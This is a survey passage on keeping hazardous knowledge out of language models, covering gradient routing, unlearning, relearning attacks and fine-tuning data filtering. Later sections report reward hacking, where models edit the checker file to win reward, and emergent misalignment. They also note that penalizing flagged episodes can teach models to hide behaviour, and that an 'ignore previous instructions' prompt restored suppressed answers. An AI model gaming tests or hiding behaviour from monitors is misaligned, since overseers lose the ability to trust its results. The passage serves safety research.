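The filtered models gained general knowledge because they used the saved computation to train on more of the remaining articles. SGTM required about 5 to 6% more compute but preserved more knowledge of the related sciences than the strict filter did.

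The SGTM model needed about 92 million biology tokens to relearn the subject, and the RMU model about 13 million. Some of SGTM's resistance to relearning may come from general damage to the model. Shilov and colleagues compared it with filtered models whose training they had stopped early to match its general performance. In that comparison, SGTM took about as long to relearn biology as the model trained with the weak filter. It recovered faster at first, which suggests that the method had removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

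SGTM is less successful at producing a model that is good at biology with the reserved part switched on. In the main configuration, the full model did only as well on biology as an ordinary one trained with 85% less compute. A looser version, with more reserved units and more shared parameters, did as well as an ordinary model trained with 30% less compute, but switching off its reserved part removed less biology knowledge.

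### Several versions from one training run

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, designed a method that keeps the full model competent. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM) add a small MLP for each hazardous subject alongside the main one in every layer. The outputs add up:

h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N·E_N(h_in)

E₁ is the main MLP, which is always on. The others are the subject modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off.

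When the model trains on virology text, the main MLP and the virology module make predictions together. The module learns from every batch of this text, while the shared parameters learn from only some, about half in the main experiment. Training the shared parameters on more of the batches makes the full model more knowledgeable but leaves more virology behind when the module is off. On general text, a random module is sometimes active so that the model works well with modules on or off.

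Roland and colleagues measure performance by compute ratio. A ratio of 0.6 means a model predicts a subject as well as the ordinary model did 60% of the way through training. The team first trained 26-million-parameter models on children's stories and made four of the 48 topics removable. The last column shows the ratio after retraining on a small sample of the removed topics.

| Method | General | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed topics, retrained |
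|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Add-on fine-tuning (LoRA) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Unlearning (MaxEnt) | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

LoRA freezes a model trained only on the general text, then trains a small removable set of extra weights for each topic. MaxEnt trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about the unwanted text, but retraining almost completely reversed this effect. Even filtering leaves a ratio of 0.78 on removed topics, probably because children's stories have so much in common.

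The next models had 800 million parameters. They were trained on 16 billion general tokens, plus about 40 million tokens each on virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, a stand-in for specialized code. GRAM and LoRA both performed about as well as filtering. GRAM produced five versions of the model (one with no modules and one with each single module) from one training run, while filtering needed five runs.

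Four modules that can each be switched on or off allow 16 combinations. GRAM's virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, although no more than one had been active at a time during training. LoRA add-ons interfered with one another when Roland and colleagues combined them.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. GRAM stayed close to filtering at every size. Larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on removed subjects, but they were still better at those subjects than smaller ones in absolute terms, as Roland and colleagues acknowledge. They trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes. The 5-billion-parameter GRAM model also did unexpectedly well on the subject it kept, which they attribute to a change in the training procedure.

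### When half the labels are missing

GRAM showed its clearest advantage over filtering and LoRA when Roland and colleagues hid the labels for half of the training data in a test with 400-million-parameter models. Filtering and LoRA treated the unlabeled text as general text, while GRAM trained on it with every module active and learning. With the modules off, GRAM's compute ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60, compared with 0.85 for both other methods. Its ratio on general text was 0.96, compared with 0.99 for the others.

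The labels were hidden without regard to what the text said. Real classifiers make more systematic mistakes, such as missing dangerous procedures described in everyday words, and a module trained on scientific papers may not absorb those descriptions. The earlier experiment with 20 virology tokens suggests that absorption can extend beyond the labeled data, but Cloud and colleagues tested removal only on technical biology texts. Roland and colleagues list systematic label errors as an open question.

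### Different users, different knowledge

Companies that restrict dangerous capabilities usually either give a user access to a whole model or send them to a weaker one. With GRAM, a vetted biosecurity lab could use a model with the virology module on, while everyone else used the same model with the module off. The forum post *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering* suggests extending this control to other knowledge, such as details about a lab's employees or the hardware running the model.

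The company AE Studio developed GRAM with Anthropic. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the results as preliminary. GRAM has not been used in any production model, and Anthropic is "not sure it ever will be."

Restrictions can also interact. In *Capability-Gated Language Models*, Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) adapted an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model so that they could weaken selected components for each user. A user subject to two restrictions gets the stricter setting for every component. Combined restrictions tended to suppress hazardous knowledge at least as well as single ones, but two restrictions that each did little harm alone could together damage the model's fluency and general knowledge. Users can share answers, so a developer has to consider what a group could learn from all its members' versions of the model.

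When Vanagas and colleagues tested the individual restrictions on questions they had not used to choose the settings, the suppression fell by at least half, and the cybersecurity restriction no longer lowered scores. They changed the model after ordinary pretraining, whereas GRAM separates the subjects from the start, so these results are weak evidence against GRAM.

### What the developer can undo

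If a classifier mistakes a harmless vaccine page for hazardous virology, a filter deletes the page before the model can learn from it. With GRAM, the virology module still learns from the page, and the developer can restore that knowledge by turning the module on. But this also restores everything else in the module, so the developer can't release the vaccine knowledge and hold back the pathogen research without more training.

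The switch can also be partial. Roland and colleagues replaced m with a weight between 0 and 1 and found that performance on a subject rose smoothly with the weight, while general performance stayed the same. A developer could therefore downweight knowledge after training, choose a different weight for each user and change it at any time. The experiment measured only how well the model predicted text, so it is unclear whether a virology module at half weight would be safe. Halving the weight could easily weaken useful answers as well as dangerous ones.

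The developer has to choose the subjects before pretraining. If a new hazard turns up later, there is no module to switch off, and the options are retraining, unlearning or blocking requests.

### Ways around the switch

Even when a module is switched off, a user can supply the missing knowledge by pasting virology papers into the prompt. Shilov and colleagues expect SGTM to have this weakness, as filtering does. A very capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from general biology. A commenter in a discussion of Roland and colleagues' work on the forum LessWrong asked whether GRAM would still be useful in that case. Someone replied that the developer of a closed model could monitor what users supply and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Monitoring works less well when the model reasons from harmless facts, since the prompt may contain nothing suspicious.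 None of these experiments tested a model capable enough to settle the question.

The experiments also relied on proxies, such as Spanish and Wikipedia biology in place of weapons knowledge. Shilov and colleagues' models were too small for meaningful tests of dangerous capabilities. GRAM's training data covered real dual-use subjects, but Roland and colleagues measured prediction loss, not whether a model could help someone carry out a dangerous task. Their simulated attacker retrained the 800-million-parameter models on only about half a million tokens per subject, while O'Brien and colleagues' strongest attacks on filtered models used 300 million. Roland and colleagues have not tested whether the separation survives later training to make the model an assistant.

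Some hazardous knowledge may also be too closely tied to useful knowledge to separate. Roland and colleagues list as an open question whether virology depends so heavily on general biology that even filtering could not remove one without damaging the other.

Finally, the developer has to protect the full model, because anyone who steals it can switch on every module without retraining. Filtering the training data avoids this risk because no such model exists. Deleting the modules before releasing a model's weights protects the public copy, but the developer must keep a complete copy to be able to reverse the removal.

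## Does unlearning remove knowledge or only suppress it?

Filtering and isolation require a developer to name the harmful subject before pretraining. Unlearning is for subjects that turn out to be a problem in a finished model. It may remove the knowledge from the model's parameters, or only suppress it, so that the model stops using information that is still there. Someone who asks ordinary questions may notice no difference, but someone who retrains the model can bring suppressed knowledge back.

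### Exact unlearning

The strictest definition of unlearning comes from work on privacy. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, wanted to let people withdraw their data from trained models, as privacy laws in Europe and California can require. Their definition requires removal. Training on an item and then unlearning it must produce the same distribution of models as never training on it. They reject differential privacy, which is in effect a form of downweighting, because its cap on how much any one item can affect a model is never zero.

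Retraining from scratch without the item meets this definition. Bourtoule and colleagues designed a cheaper way to meet it, called SISA:

1. Split the training data into shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. Train a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Combine the models' answers, for example by majority vote.
4. To unlearn an item, retrain only the model for its shard, starting from the last copy saved before its slice.

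With 20 shards of 50 slices each, unlearning 8 items from a set of shopping records was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-recognition task, unlearning 39 items was only 1.36 times as fast, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points because each model had too little data. Starting from pretrained models reduced the drop to about two points.

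The savings shrink as deletions spread across the shards. If the deleted items are distributed at random, 8 deletions affect about 7 of the 20 shards on average, and 39 affect about 17. Knowledge of a pathogen comes from many documents, so a developer would first have to find them all and then probably retrain almost every shard. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) uses "untraining" for removing the influence of particular data points and "unlearning" for removing a behavior or ability based on a few representative examples. Most developers worried about dangerous knowledge want unlearning in this sense.

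### Three approximate methods

Approximate unlearning fine-tunes the finished model on a forget set, usually together with a retain set that protects other abilities.

Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training by adjusting the parameters to raise the loss on the forget set. The loss has no upper limit, and *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) shows that an example can keep changing the parameters just as much after the model has forgotten it. These updates also disturb parameters that the model needs for everything else. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on TOFU, a set of questions about 200 invented authors. When the model had to forget 1% of the authors, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth update and then deteriorated drastically. On a larger forget set, the model's general performance fell to zero and its answers became gibberish. Stopping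 early helps, but Zhang and colleagues found no pattern that would tell a developer when to stop.

Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), multiplies each push by a weight that shrinks as the model forgets the example:

W = 2π^β / (π^β + π₀^β)

Here π is the probability that the model now gives to the unwanted answer, π₀ is the probability that the original model gave it, and β controls how quickly the weight falls. At the start the two probabilities are equal, so W = 1. Suppose the original probability was 0.2 and unlearning has reduced it to 0.002. With β = 1,

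W = 2 × 0.002 / (0.002 + 0.2) ≈ 0.02

so this example now pushes with 2% of the force it would have under gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, the weight is still 0.77, and as β approaches zero NPO turns into gradient ascent. When the task was to forget 10% of the authors, NPO with a retain set was the only method Zhang and colleagues tested that forgot them convincingly and kept most of the model's general ability.

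RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, changes the model's internal activations instead of targeting its answers. In the notation of Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, it minimizes

‖h(t) − c·u‖²

for every token t in the forget set, where h(t) is the list of activations at a chosen layer, u is a random direction and c sets how far to push. Later layers then receive something close to noise when the text concerns the forgotten topic. A second term keeps the activations on the retain set close to their original values.

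*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu et al., 2025) cites an analysis that attributes much of this effect to noise that the treated model adds when it detects a hazardous topic, rather than to forgetting. A model that works this way must still recognize the topic, and it may still know the facts.

### Testing whether the information is gone

*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) defines removal as zero mutual information between the answer to a question and the model's parameters after unlearning. For example, if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948, and the model had learned that date, its parameters after unlearning should not be predictably different. If they would be, they still contain information about the date.

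Nobody can calculate that for a real model, so Deeb and Roger use retraining as a test. Retraining a model on the forgotten facts and then asking about the same facts would prove little, because the model might simply have learned them again. They avoid this problem by testing it on other facts:

1. Collect facts that are no help in guessing one another, such as the years of unrelated historical events.
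2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Retrain the model on 628 of the facts.
4. Test it on the remaining 157.

Retraining on some of the facts should not bring back the others if the knowledge is gone, but it can if the model has only learned a general tendency not to output such facts, because retraining can undo that tendency for all of them.

The test was run on the language model Llama 3 8B, using historical dates, general exam questions and a version of the WMDP hazard questions without overlapping items. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent with a retain set, RMU, and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that reduced accuracy on retained material by no more than 5%. After retraining, the unlearned models recovered at least 88% of the accuracy of an original model given the same retraining. This is consistent with how quickly RMU-treated models relearned medicine and biology in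 the comparisons with filtering and SGTM.

The 88% includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge still came back. If the original model scored 70% on four-option questions, an unlearned model at 88% of that would score 62%, which is 81% of the original's margin over chance. Accuracy on the forgotten dates remained high after retraining even when Deeb and Roger applied RMU so forcefully that accuracy on material the model was meant to retain dropped to 25%.

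Results differed for facts the model had learned recently. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned it on random birthdays for invented people, then unlearned them. Recovery was below 35% for gradient ascent and for training on wrong answers, though still high for RMU. A control model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2% after the same retraining, so learning some of the birthdays helps little in guessing the others. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning stores facts more superficially than pretraining does. TOFU's invented authors also enter the model through fine-tuning, so NPO's good results there may not carry over to knowledge from pretraining.

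A low score on this test does not prove removal, since a method might hide each fact in a different part of the model. The test also cannot show whether a skill such as programming is gone, because practice on some coding problems teaches a model to solve others even if the original skill was removed.

Image classifiers show the same pattern. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee et al., 2026) examined 12 unlearning methods and found that most changed only the model's final decision and left the information in its intermediate layers.

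### Training a fresh network

A model could behave as if it had never learned something and still contain the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They compared a 100-million-parameter model trained on equal amounts of English and Korean with an "oracle" model trained only on the English. They fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs almost perfectly matched the oracle's in both languages. When they then trained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster.

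They also trained a randomly initialized network to imitate the oracle, a process called distillation. This network learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. Distillation passes on what the teacher's outputs reveal, and a randomly initialized network has no knowledge of Korean left in its parameters from earlier training.

A developer who needs unlearning has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues suppressed Korean with standard unlearning methods and used the resulting models as teachers, distilling them into fresh networks. These students relearned Korean far more slowly than their teachers, in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. Results were similar in arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The teacher's quality also matters. RMU's arithmetic teacher got only 62% of the permitted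 problems right, compared with 80% for a teacher made by maximizing the model's uncertainty, and RMU's student was less resistant to relearning.

Their full method, UNDO, allows anything between keeping the suppressed network and replacing it. It mixes the old parameters θ with random numbers N before distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)·θ + α·β·N

With α = 0 the suppressed model is unchanged, and with α = β = 1 the network starts afresh. At α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, the setting for the main comparison, each parameter keeps 40% of its old value and gains a little noise. Distillation then repairs the damage. A higher α makes relearning slower but requires more repair. For Korean, protection against relearning grew roughly in proportion to the repair required and was noticeable from α = 0.2. For arithmetic, there was little protection until α reached about 0.55, so a lower setting could have damaged the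 network while protecting it hardly at all.

At its strongest setting, UNDO was as resistant to relearning as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much compute as retraining and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. But Lee and colleagues measured compute in training steps, and each distillation step also runs the teacher. If that adds about a third to the compute per step, as is typical for networks of equal size, UNDO would use roughly 80–107% as much compute as retraining. Its main advantage would then be that it doesn't require labeling the whole corpus.

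The evidence on hazardous knowledge is weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO with α = 0.25 to Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, and it became more resistant to relearning WMDP material. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, fell by an average of 4.88%, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They think the distillation step, which repairs the model, was too short because it used only 0.015% as much data as the original pretraining.

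### Slower relearning without a new network

Research from 2026 suggests that some methods can resist retraining without replacing the network. Xiao and colleagues start from the observation that a model's activations vary much more in a few dominant directions than in all the others. Unlearning mostly changes the activations along those directions, and retraining often reverses more than 90% of that change. In their simplified analysis, the share that T steps of retraining can reverse is about

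1 − exp(−a·σ²·T)

where σ² is the variance in a given direction and a is a constant. If retraining lasts long enough to reverse 95% of the change in a dominant direction, it reverses only about 3% in a direction with a hundredth of the variance.

Their method, MCU, therefore subtracts the dominant directions before calculating the unlearning loss. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that removes dominant directions from the gradients, and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of the model's MLP layers unlike the originals. The table shows Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions under Deeb and Roger's test.

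| Method | After unlearning | After retraining | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | – | 65.1% |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8% | 53.9% | 49.3% |
| RMU + CIR + MCU | 31.7% | 43.3% | 64.7% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 65.0% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

The original model scored 57.6% on the cybersecurity questions. After retraining, the RMU model regained 91% of the original model's margin over chance, while the best combination regained only 20%. At least one method therefore avoids the near-complete recovery that Deeb and Roger found. Adding MCU to plain RMU made almost no difference, so CIR accounts for much of the improvement. RMU was also harder to strengthen in biology, where adding CIR lowered accuracy after retraining only from 49.8% to 47.6%.

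A defense can also look stronger than it is if researchers test it against too few ways of retraining. Deeb and Roger searched widely for effective retraining settings and recovered the knowledge from a model with an earlier defense against fine-tuning.

Retraining can still easily reverse unlearning done with plain NPO. In *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), accuracy on hazardous biology questions rose from 26% after NPO to 63% after retraining on just 60 examples, far too few to reteach the whole subject. With an added defense, accuracy after retraining reached only 36%. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) describes another extra training stage that reduced recovery of forgotten material in a 3-billion-parameter model and also made the model better at learning new tasks. Recovery still increased when the retraining data contained more of the forgotten material.

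### Damage to other knowledge

The table also shows that RMU lowered general knowledge scores, by 12.3 points when used to unlearn cybersecurity and by 19.6 points, to 45.5%, when used to unlearn biology. Methods with CIR reduced scores on this test very little, but a broad average can hide losses in subjects close to the target.

Those subjects are hard to protect because text about them may reteach the forgotten material. The first version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which used an earlier method related to RMU, therefore took its retain set from general Wikipedia text instead of text about harmless biology and programming. Such a set does little to protect the model's knowledge of ordinary virology.

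Errors in the forget set cause further damage. In *What to Forget in Unlearning?*, Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) point out that a developer asked to suppress a song or book may not know which documents taught the model to reproduce it. When they chose the forget set knowing how they would test the result, they suppressed the requested text almost completely, but they also damaged other content, and some models lost general ability.

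Unlearning can also do more harm when the forget set includes facts the model never knew. In an experiment in *Confess What You Know* (2026), a score on retained material fell from 0.995 to 0.888 when the forget set contained only known facts, and to 0.485 when it also contained unknown ones. The 0.888 was measured after 24 steps and the 0.485 after 36, which may explain part of the gap. A pretraining filter has no equivalent problem, since deleting a page unnecessarily at worst deprives the model of that page.

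Forgetting can spread in useful ways too. A model that unlearns instructions for theft may also stop explaining how to make a bomb, perhaps because it processes different kinds of harmful answers similarly. But *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that unlearning in one language does not always carry over to others and can reinforce harmful content in those languages.

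### Can the model still recognize and decline the topic?

Researchers disagree about how an unlearned model should respond to a question on the forgotten topic. Some only require it to avoid the unwanted content, while others want it to reply "I don't know". Gradient ascent tends to produce repeated words or gibberish. Models trained to reply "I don't know" begin to give that reply to commonsense questions too. NPO with a retain set gives fluent but wrong answers, like those of a model that never learned the facts. These answers can mislead users, just as the filtered model's answer about botulism could.

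A model may give a harmless response because it lacks the relevant knowledge or because it refuses. *SoSBench* (2025) distinguishes these cases by checking whether the model indicates that it could answer the question. Most of the harmless responses it examined came from models that seemed to have the knowledge but refused to use it. If unlearning works perfectly, it removes the knowledge, so the model cannot answer even if it does not refuse.

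Some methods teach refusal and forgetting together. *DUET* (2026) trains a model to imitate a copy of itself that is instructed to decline questions about Harry Potter. Those instructions alone lowered the copy's score on such questions from 39.99 to 4.52, but a prompt telling it to ignore previous instructions brought the score back to 37.62. The trained model's score stayed low with the same prompt. This shows resistance to one kind of prompt, but not whether retraining would restore the model's answers.

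Barez and colleagues warn that unlearning can create blind spots. A model that has unlearned a type of software flaw may fail to detect it in a user's program, or may write it into new code. Filtering pretraining data raises the same dispute, and there is little direct evidence in either case. RMU may be an exception if it works mainly by detecting the topic and adding noise, because the model could still recognize the topic to some degree but couldn't produce sensible text about it.

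### Knowledge with good and bad uses

Barez and colleagues' main objection to unlearning would apply even if a method removed its target perfectly. A dangerous capability often combines pieces of knowledge that are harmless separately. A model that has unlearned particular software attacks might work them out again from ordinary programming knowledge, and removing that knowledge would ruin the model for most users. A vulnerability report helps both security engineers and attackers, so no forget set can separate the two uses.

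They conclude that unlearning is better suited to removing specific data, such as personal information, than to controlling capabilities. Their paper is a review, and some of its warnings are untested, including that a model might find new routes to a chemical after unlearning a known one. But the team behind WMDP faced the same dilemma in practice. It wrote chemistry questions to measure hazardous knowledge and chose not to unlearn chemistry, because it was unsure that the benefits would outweigh the damage to general ability.

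### Reversing an unlearning mistake

A developer who suppresses harmless knowledge by mistake can usually restore it with a little retraining. If they kept a copy of the original model, they can instead correct the forget set and run unlearning again from that copy. The same approach works for hazardous facts that the forget set missed. It is better than running another round of unlearning on the modified model, because the damage from successive rounds accumulates.

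If unlearning is easy to reverse, anyone else who can train the model can also reverse it. That includes anyone who downloads an open-weight model and, if the developer offers fine-tuning, customers of a closed one. Some may reverse it accidentally, since fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data can restore suppressed knowledge. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes this largely to similarities in syntax, so harmless text may be enough if its sentences are structured like those the model was trained to forget.

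Distillation into a fresh network makes unlearning hard for outsiders to reverse, but a developer who keeps the original model can return to it immediately. As with GRAM, the developer then has to protect that original from theft.

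## Does filtering fine-tuning data stop a model from learning bad behavior?

Fine-tuning uses far less text than pretraining, often only a few thousand examples. Developers can inspect that much data closely, and if they find a mistake, they can repeat the short training run from the original model. But such a small set can also change how a model behaves on subjects that none of the examples mention.

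Betley and colleagues discovered this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned a model to answer coding requests with insecure code and no warning, as Dubiński, Betley and colleagues recount in *Conditional misalignment* (2026). The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to programming. Training on the same code did not have this effect on the standard test questions when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. The model apparently learns what kind of assistant would give such an answer, which depends on the request as well as the answer.

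Some data that causes emergent misalignment contains nothing harmful. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) produced emergent misalignment by training on unusual tastes in art and music, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. A harm classifier would be unlikely to flag those examples.

Developers have four main ways to treat the examples they flag. They can drop the examples, give them less weight, penalize the model for the behavior, or keep the examples and add an instruction that explains the behavior.

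### Dropping examples

Removing bad examples works well if the developer can find them all. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a model writes a solution to an arithmetic puzzle but can also edit the file that checks it. Editing the check earns the reward without solving the puzzle, an example of reward hacking. The team fine-tuned models on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, all of which passed the check, about 1.2% by cheating.

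The models then went through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Afterward, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on over 96% of puzzles, but it did not learn to cheat without the fine-tuning. When Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheating solutions from the fine-tuning set, it almost never cheated and solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than under any other treatment they tried. Llama 3.1 8B never learned to cheat, even when fine-tuned on the cheating solutions.

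Most fine-tuning data isn't labeled as harmful or harmless, so a developer has to predict which examples will do damage. In *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026), an AI auditor reads the dataset before training and rates how strongly and broadly the data pushes a model toward misbehavior. A statistical model combines these ratings with earlier results to forecast which kinds of misbehavior will increase. A classifier then reads each example alongside the forecast and drops those that show the predicted behavior. The process repeats until the forecasts are no worse than those for harmless data.

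The researchers tried this on 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public chat dataset, all of which had passed OpenAI's content filter. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on the resulting data and audited it with Petri, a tool that uses one AI model to probe another over many turns of conversation.

| Treatment of the data | Rise in measured misalignment |
|---|---|
| Forecast-based filtering | 0.09 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.12 |
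| No filtering | 0.13 |
| Random deletion of half | 0.21 |

According to the paper, the error bar for forecast-based filtering overlaps the result for no filtering, so the advantage is not clearly established. Another reason for caution is that random deletion changed the score by 0.08, twice the gap between forecast-based filtering and no filtering.

On multiple-choice tests, misalignment increased least with the forecast-based filter in all four models, though the ordinary classifier tied with it in one. But the results were mixed when the filter was compared with randomly deleting the same number of examples. The forecaster had also learned from multiple-choice results, so it may predict those better than behavior in conversation.

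### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Fine-tuning on harmless data can make a model more willing to answer harmful requests, as math problems did in *Safety Pretraining*. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, try to find the examples most responsible. They record a model's activations for 100 harmful requests, each paired with an answer that complies and one that refuses. The average difference between the two gives a compliance direction v. Each training example then gets the score

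s = (h(y′) − h(y))·v

where y′ is the answer in the training data, y is the answer the original model would give, and h is the average of the activations over an answer. A high score means that the example pushes the model toward compliance. To save computation, they estimate h(y) from the activations at the end of the request.

The researchers took 10,000 examples each from two public datasets, Alpaca and Dolly, and dropped the 20% with the highest scores. The table shows attack success rates on one set of harmful requests.

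| Model and dataset | Before fine-tuning | All examples | Riskiest 20% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Alpaca | 12.75% | 23.75% | 14.25% |
| Llama 3 8B, Dolly | 12.75% | 79.00% | 60.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Alpaca | 11.00% | 61.75% | 32.50% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Dolly | 11.00% | 80.50% | 47.00% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Alpaca | 9.50% | 61.75% | 26.75% |

The paper's results for Qwen2.5 on Dolly repeat six figures from the Llama 3 results exactly, probably because of a copying error, so the table omits them.

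Filtering prevented between 29% and 86% of the increase, but every filtered model was still less safe than the original. The choice of examples mattered. Dropping the 20% picked out by another method, GradSafe, only lowered the rate for Llama 3.1 on Alpaca to 58.25%.

Zhang and colleagues also found that a fine-tuned model's activations still separated harmful requests from harmless ones. Its refusals weakened because it became more compliant in general. This supports the earlier suspicion about the *Safety Pretraining* models, that a model can recognize a harmful request and comply anyway. The riskiest examples tended to be open-ended questions with long answers, so a developer who removes them may lose some of the most detailed material.

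### Traits that pass through clean data

Even a perfect filter for visible content can miss something. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model picks up a trait from another through apparently unrelated data. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of random numbers.
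2. Delete every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators.
3. Fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining answers, without mentioning cats.
4. Ask the student to name its favorite animal.

The student often says cats. No reader could find a cat in the numbers, so inspecting the content more carefully would not help.

The effect seems fragile, at least in open models. Nief and colleagues found it when they trained LoRA add-ons but not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. In one setup, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% with the system prompt used in training, but only to 12.9% with no system prompt. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service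 works, so it is unclear whether the same explanation applies there.

Another team eliminated the effect by masking the loss on tokens where the teacher and student would have predicted differently. This requires access to both models. A developer who distrusts the teacher but can't compare the two models' predictions would be safer dropping all the data the teacher generated.

### Giving examples less weight

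The fine-tuning study in the first section that used learned weights found little benefit from weighting alone, though its weights may have been nearly equal. The closest other evidence comes from diluting bad examples with harmless ones, which reduces the bad examples' share of the total loss.

Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. But with a system prompt requiring answers formatted as a Python string, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code and 25.0% with 90%. For GPT-4.1, the corresponding rates were 31.2% and 43.3%. The expected-value model favors removal over a small weight when harm rises this steeply and then levels off.

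Dilution also makes the problem harder to find. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. A developer who ran only general safety tests would have approved this model.

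Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of cheating solutions in sets of 2,000 examples. After reinforcement learning, Llama 3.2 3B cheated about 80% of the time whether the share was 5%, 10% or 20%, though it took longer to reach that rate with 5%. Qwen2.5 3B cheated about 19% of the time with 5% and roughly half the time with the larger shares. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the share of bad examples matters, whereas Souly and colleagues found in their poisoning study that a fixed number of bad examples was enough. But because Khalifa and colleagues kept the set size fixed, the number of bad examples rose with the share, so their results can't be used to separate the two effects.

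### Penalizing flagged episodes

In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own training examples, so developers can't filter them in advance. They can instead run a monitor that flags suspicious episodes (single attempts at a task) as they occur. They can then drop a flagged episode, so that the model learns nothing from it, or penalize it by lowering its reward.

In *Countdown-Code*, a real solution earned a reward of 1, a failure earned 0, and a successful cheat earned 1 − p, where p is the penalty. Even a penalized cheat therefore earned more than an honest failure. If the model can solve a puzzle honestly with probability q, honesty pays better on average only when

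q > 1 − p

When p = 0.25, the model must be able to solve more than 75% of puzzles before honesty yields more reward than cheating, and raising p to 0.75 lowers that threshold to 25%. In the experiment, larger penalties did reduce cheating more. Penalties brought cheating below 20% and let honest performance keep improving, whereas a strict instruction not to tamper with the tests reduced honest solutions to zero.

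The detector in that experiment was exact, because cheating required the model to edit a file. With a less reliable monitor, penalizing flagged reasoning or episodes can teach a model to hide the behavior, as Wong, Engels and Nanda discuss in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026).

### Keeping examples under an instruction

Inoculation prompting leaves the bad answers in the data but changes the requests so that the answers look like obedience. Two teams developed it independently in 2025 and published papers with the same main title. It has four steps:

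1. Write an instruction that asks for the unwanted behavior.
2. Add it to the requests in the training data, leaving the answers unchanged.
3. Fine-tune the model as usual.
4. Use the finished model without the instruction.

Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters, and the model learned both habits. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the fine-tuned model answered in English but still often used capitals.

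They suggest that the instruction makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. Suppose the model gives a Spanish answer a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.9 with it. The loss, −log p, falls from about 4.6 to 0.1, so the model has little left to learn about speaking Spanish, while the answer's capital letters are as surprising as before. Downweighting the example would equally weaken the training signal for both traits.

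Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" almost eliminated emergent misalignment from three datasets, including the insecure code and the odd tastes. The models still learned the narrow behavior, such as writing insecure code, so inoculation mainly stopped it from generalizing into broader misalignment.

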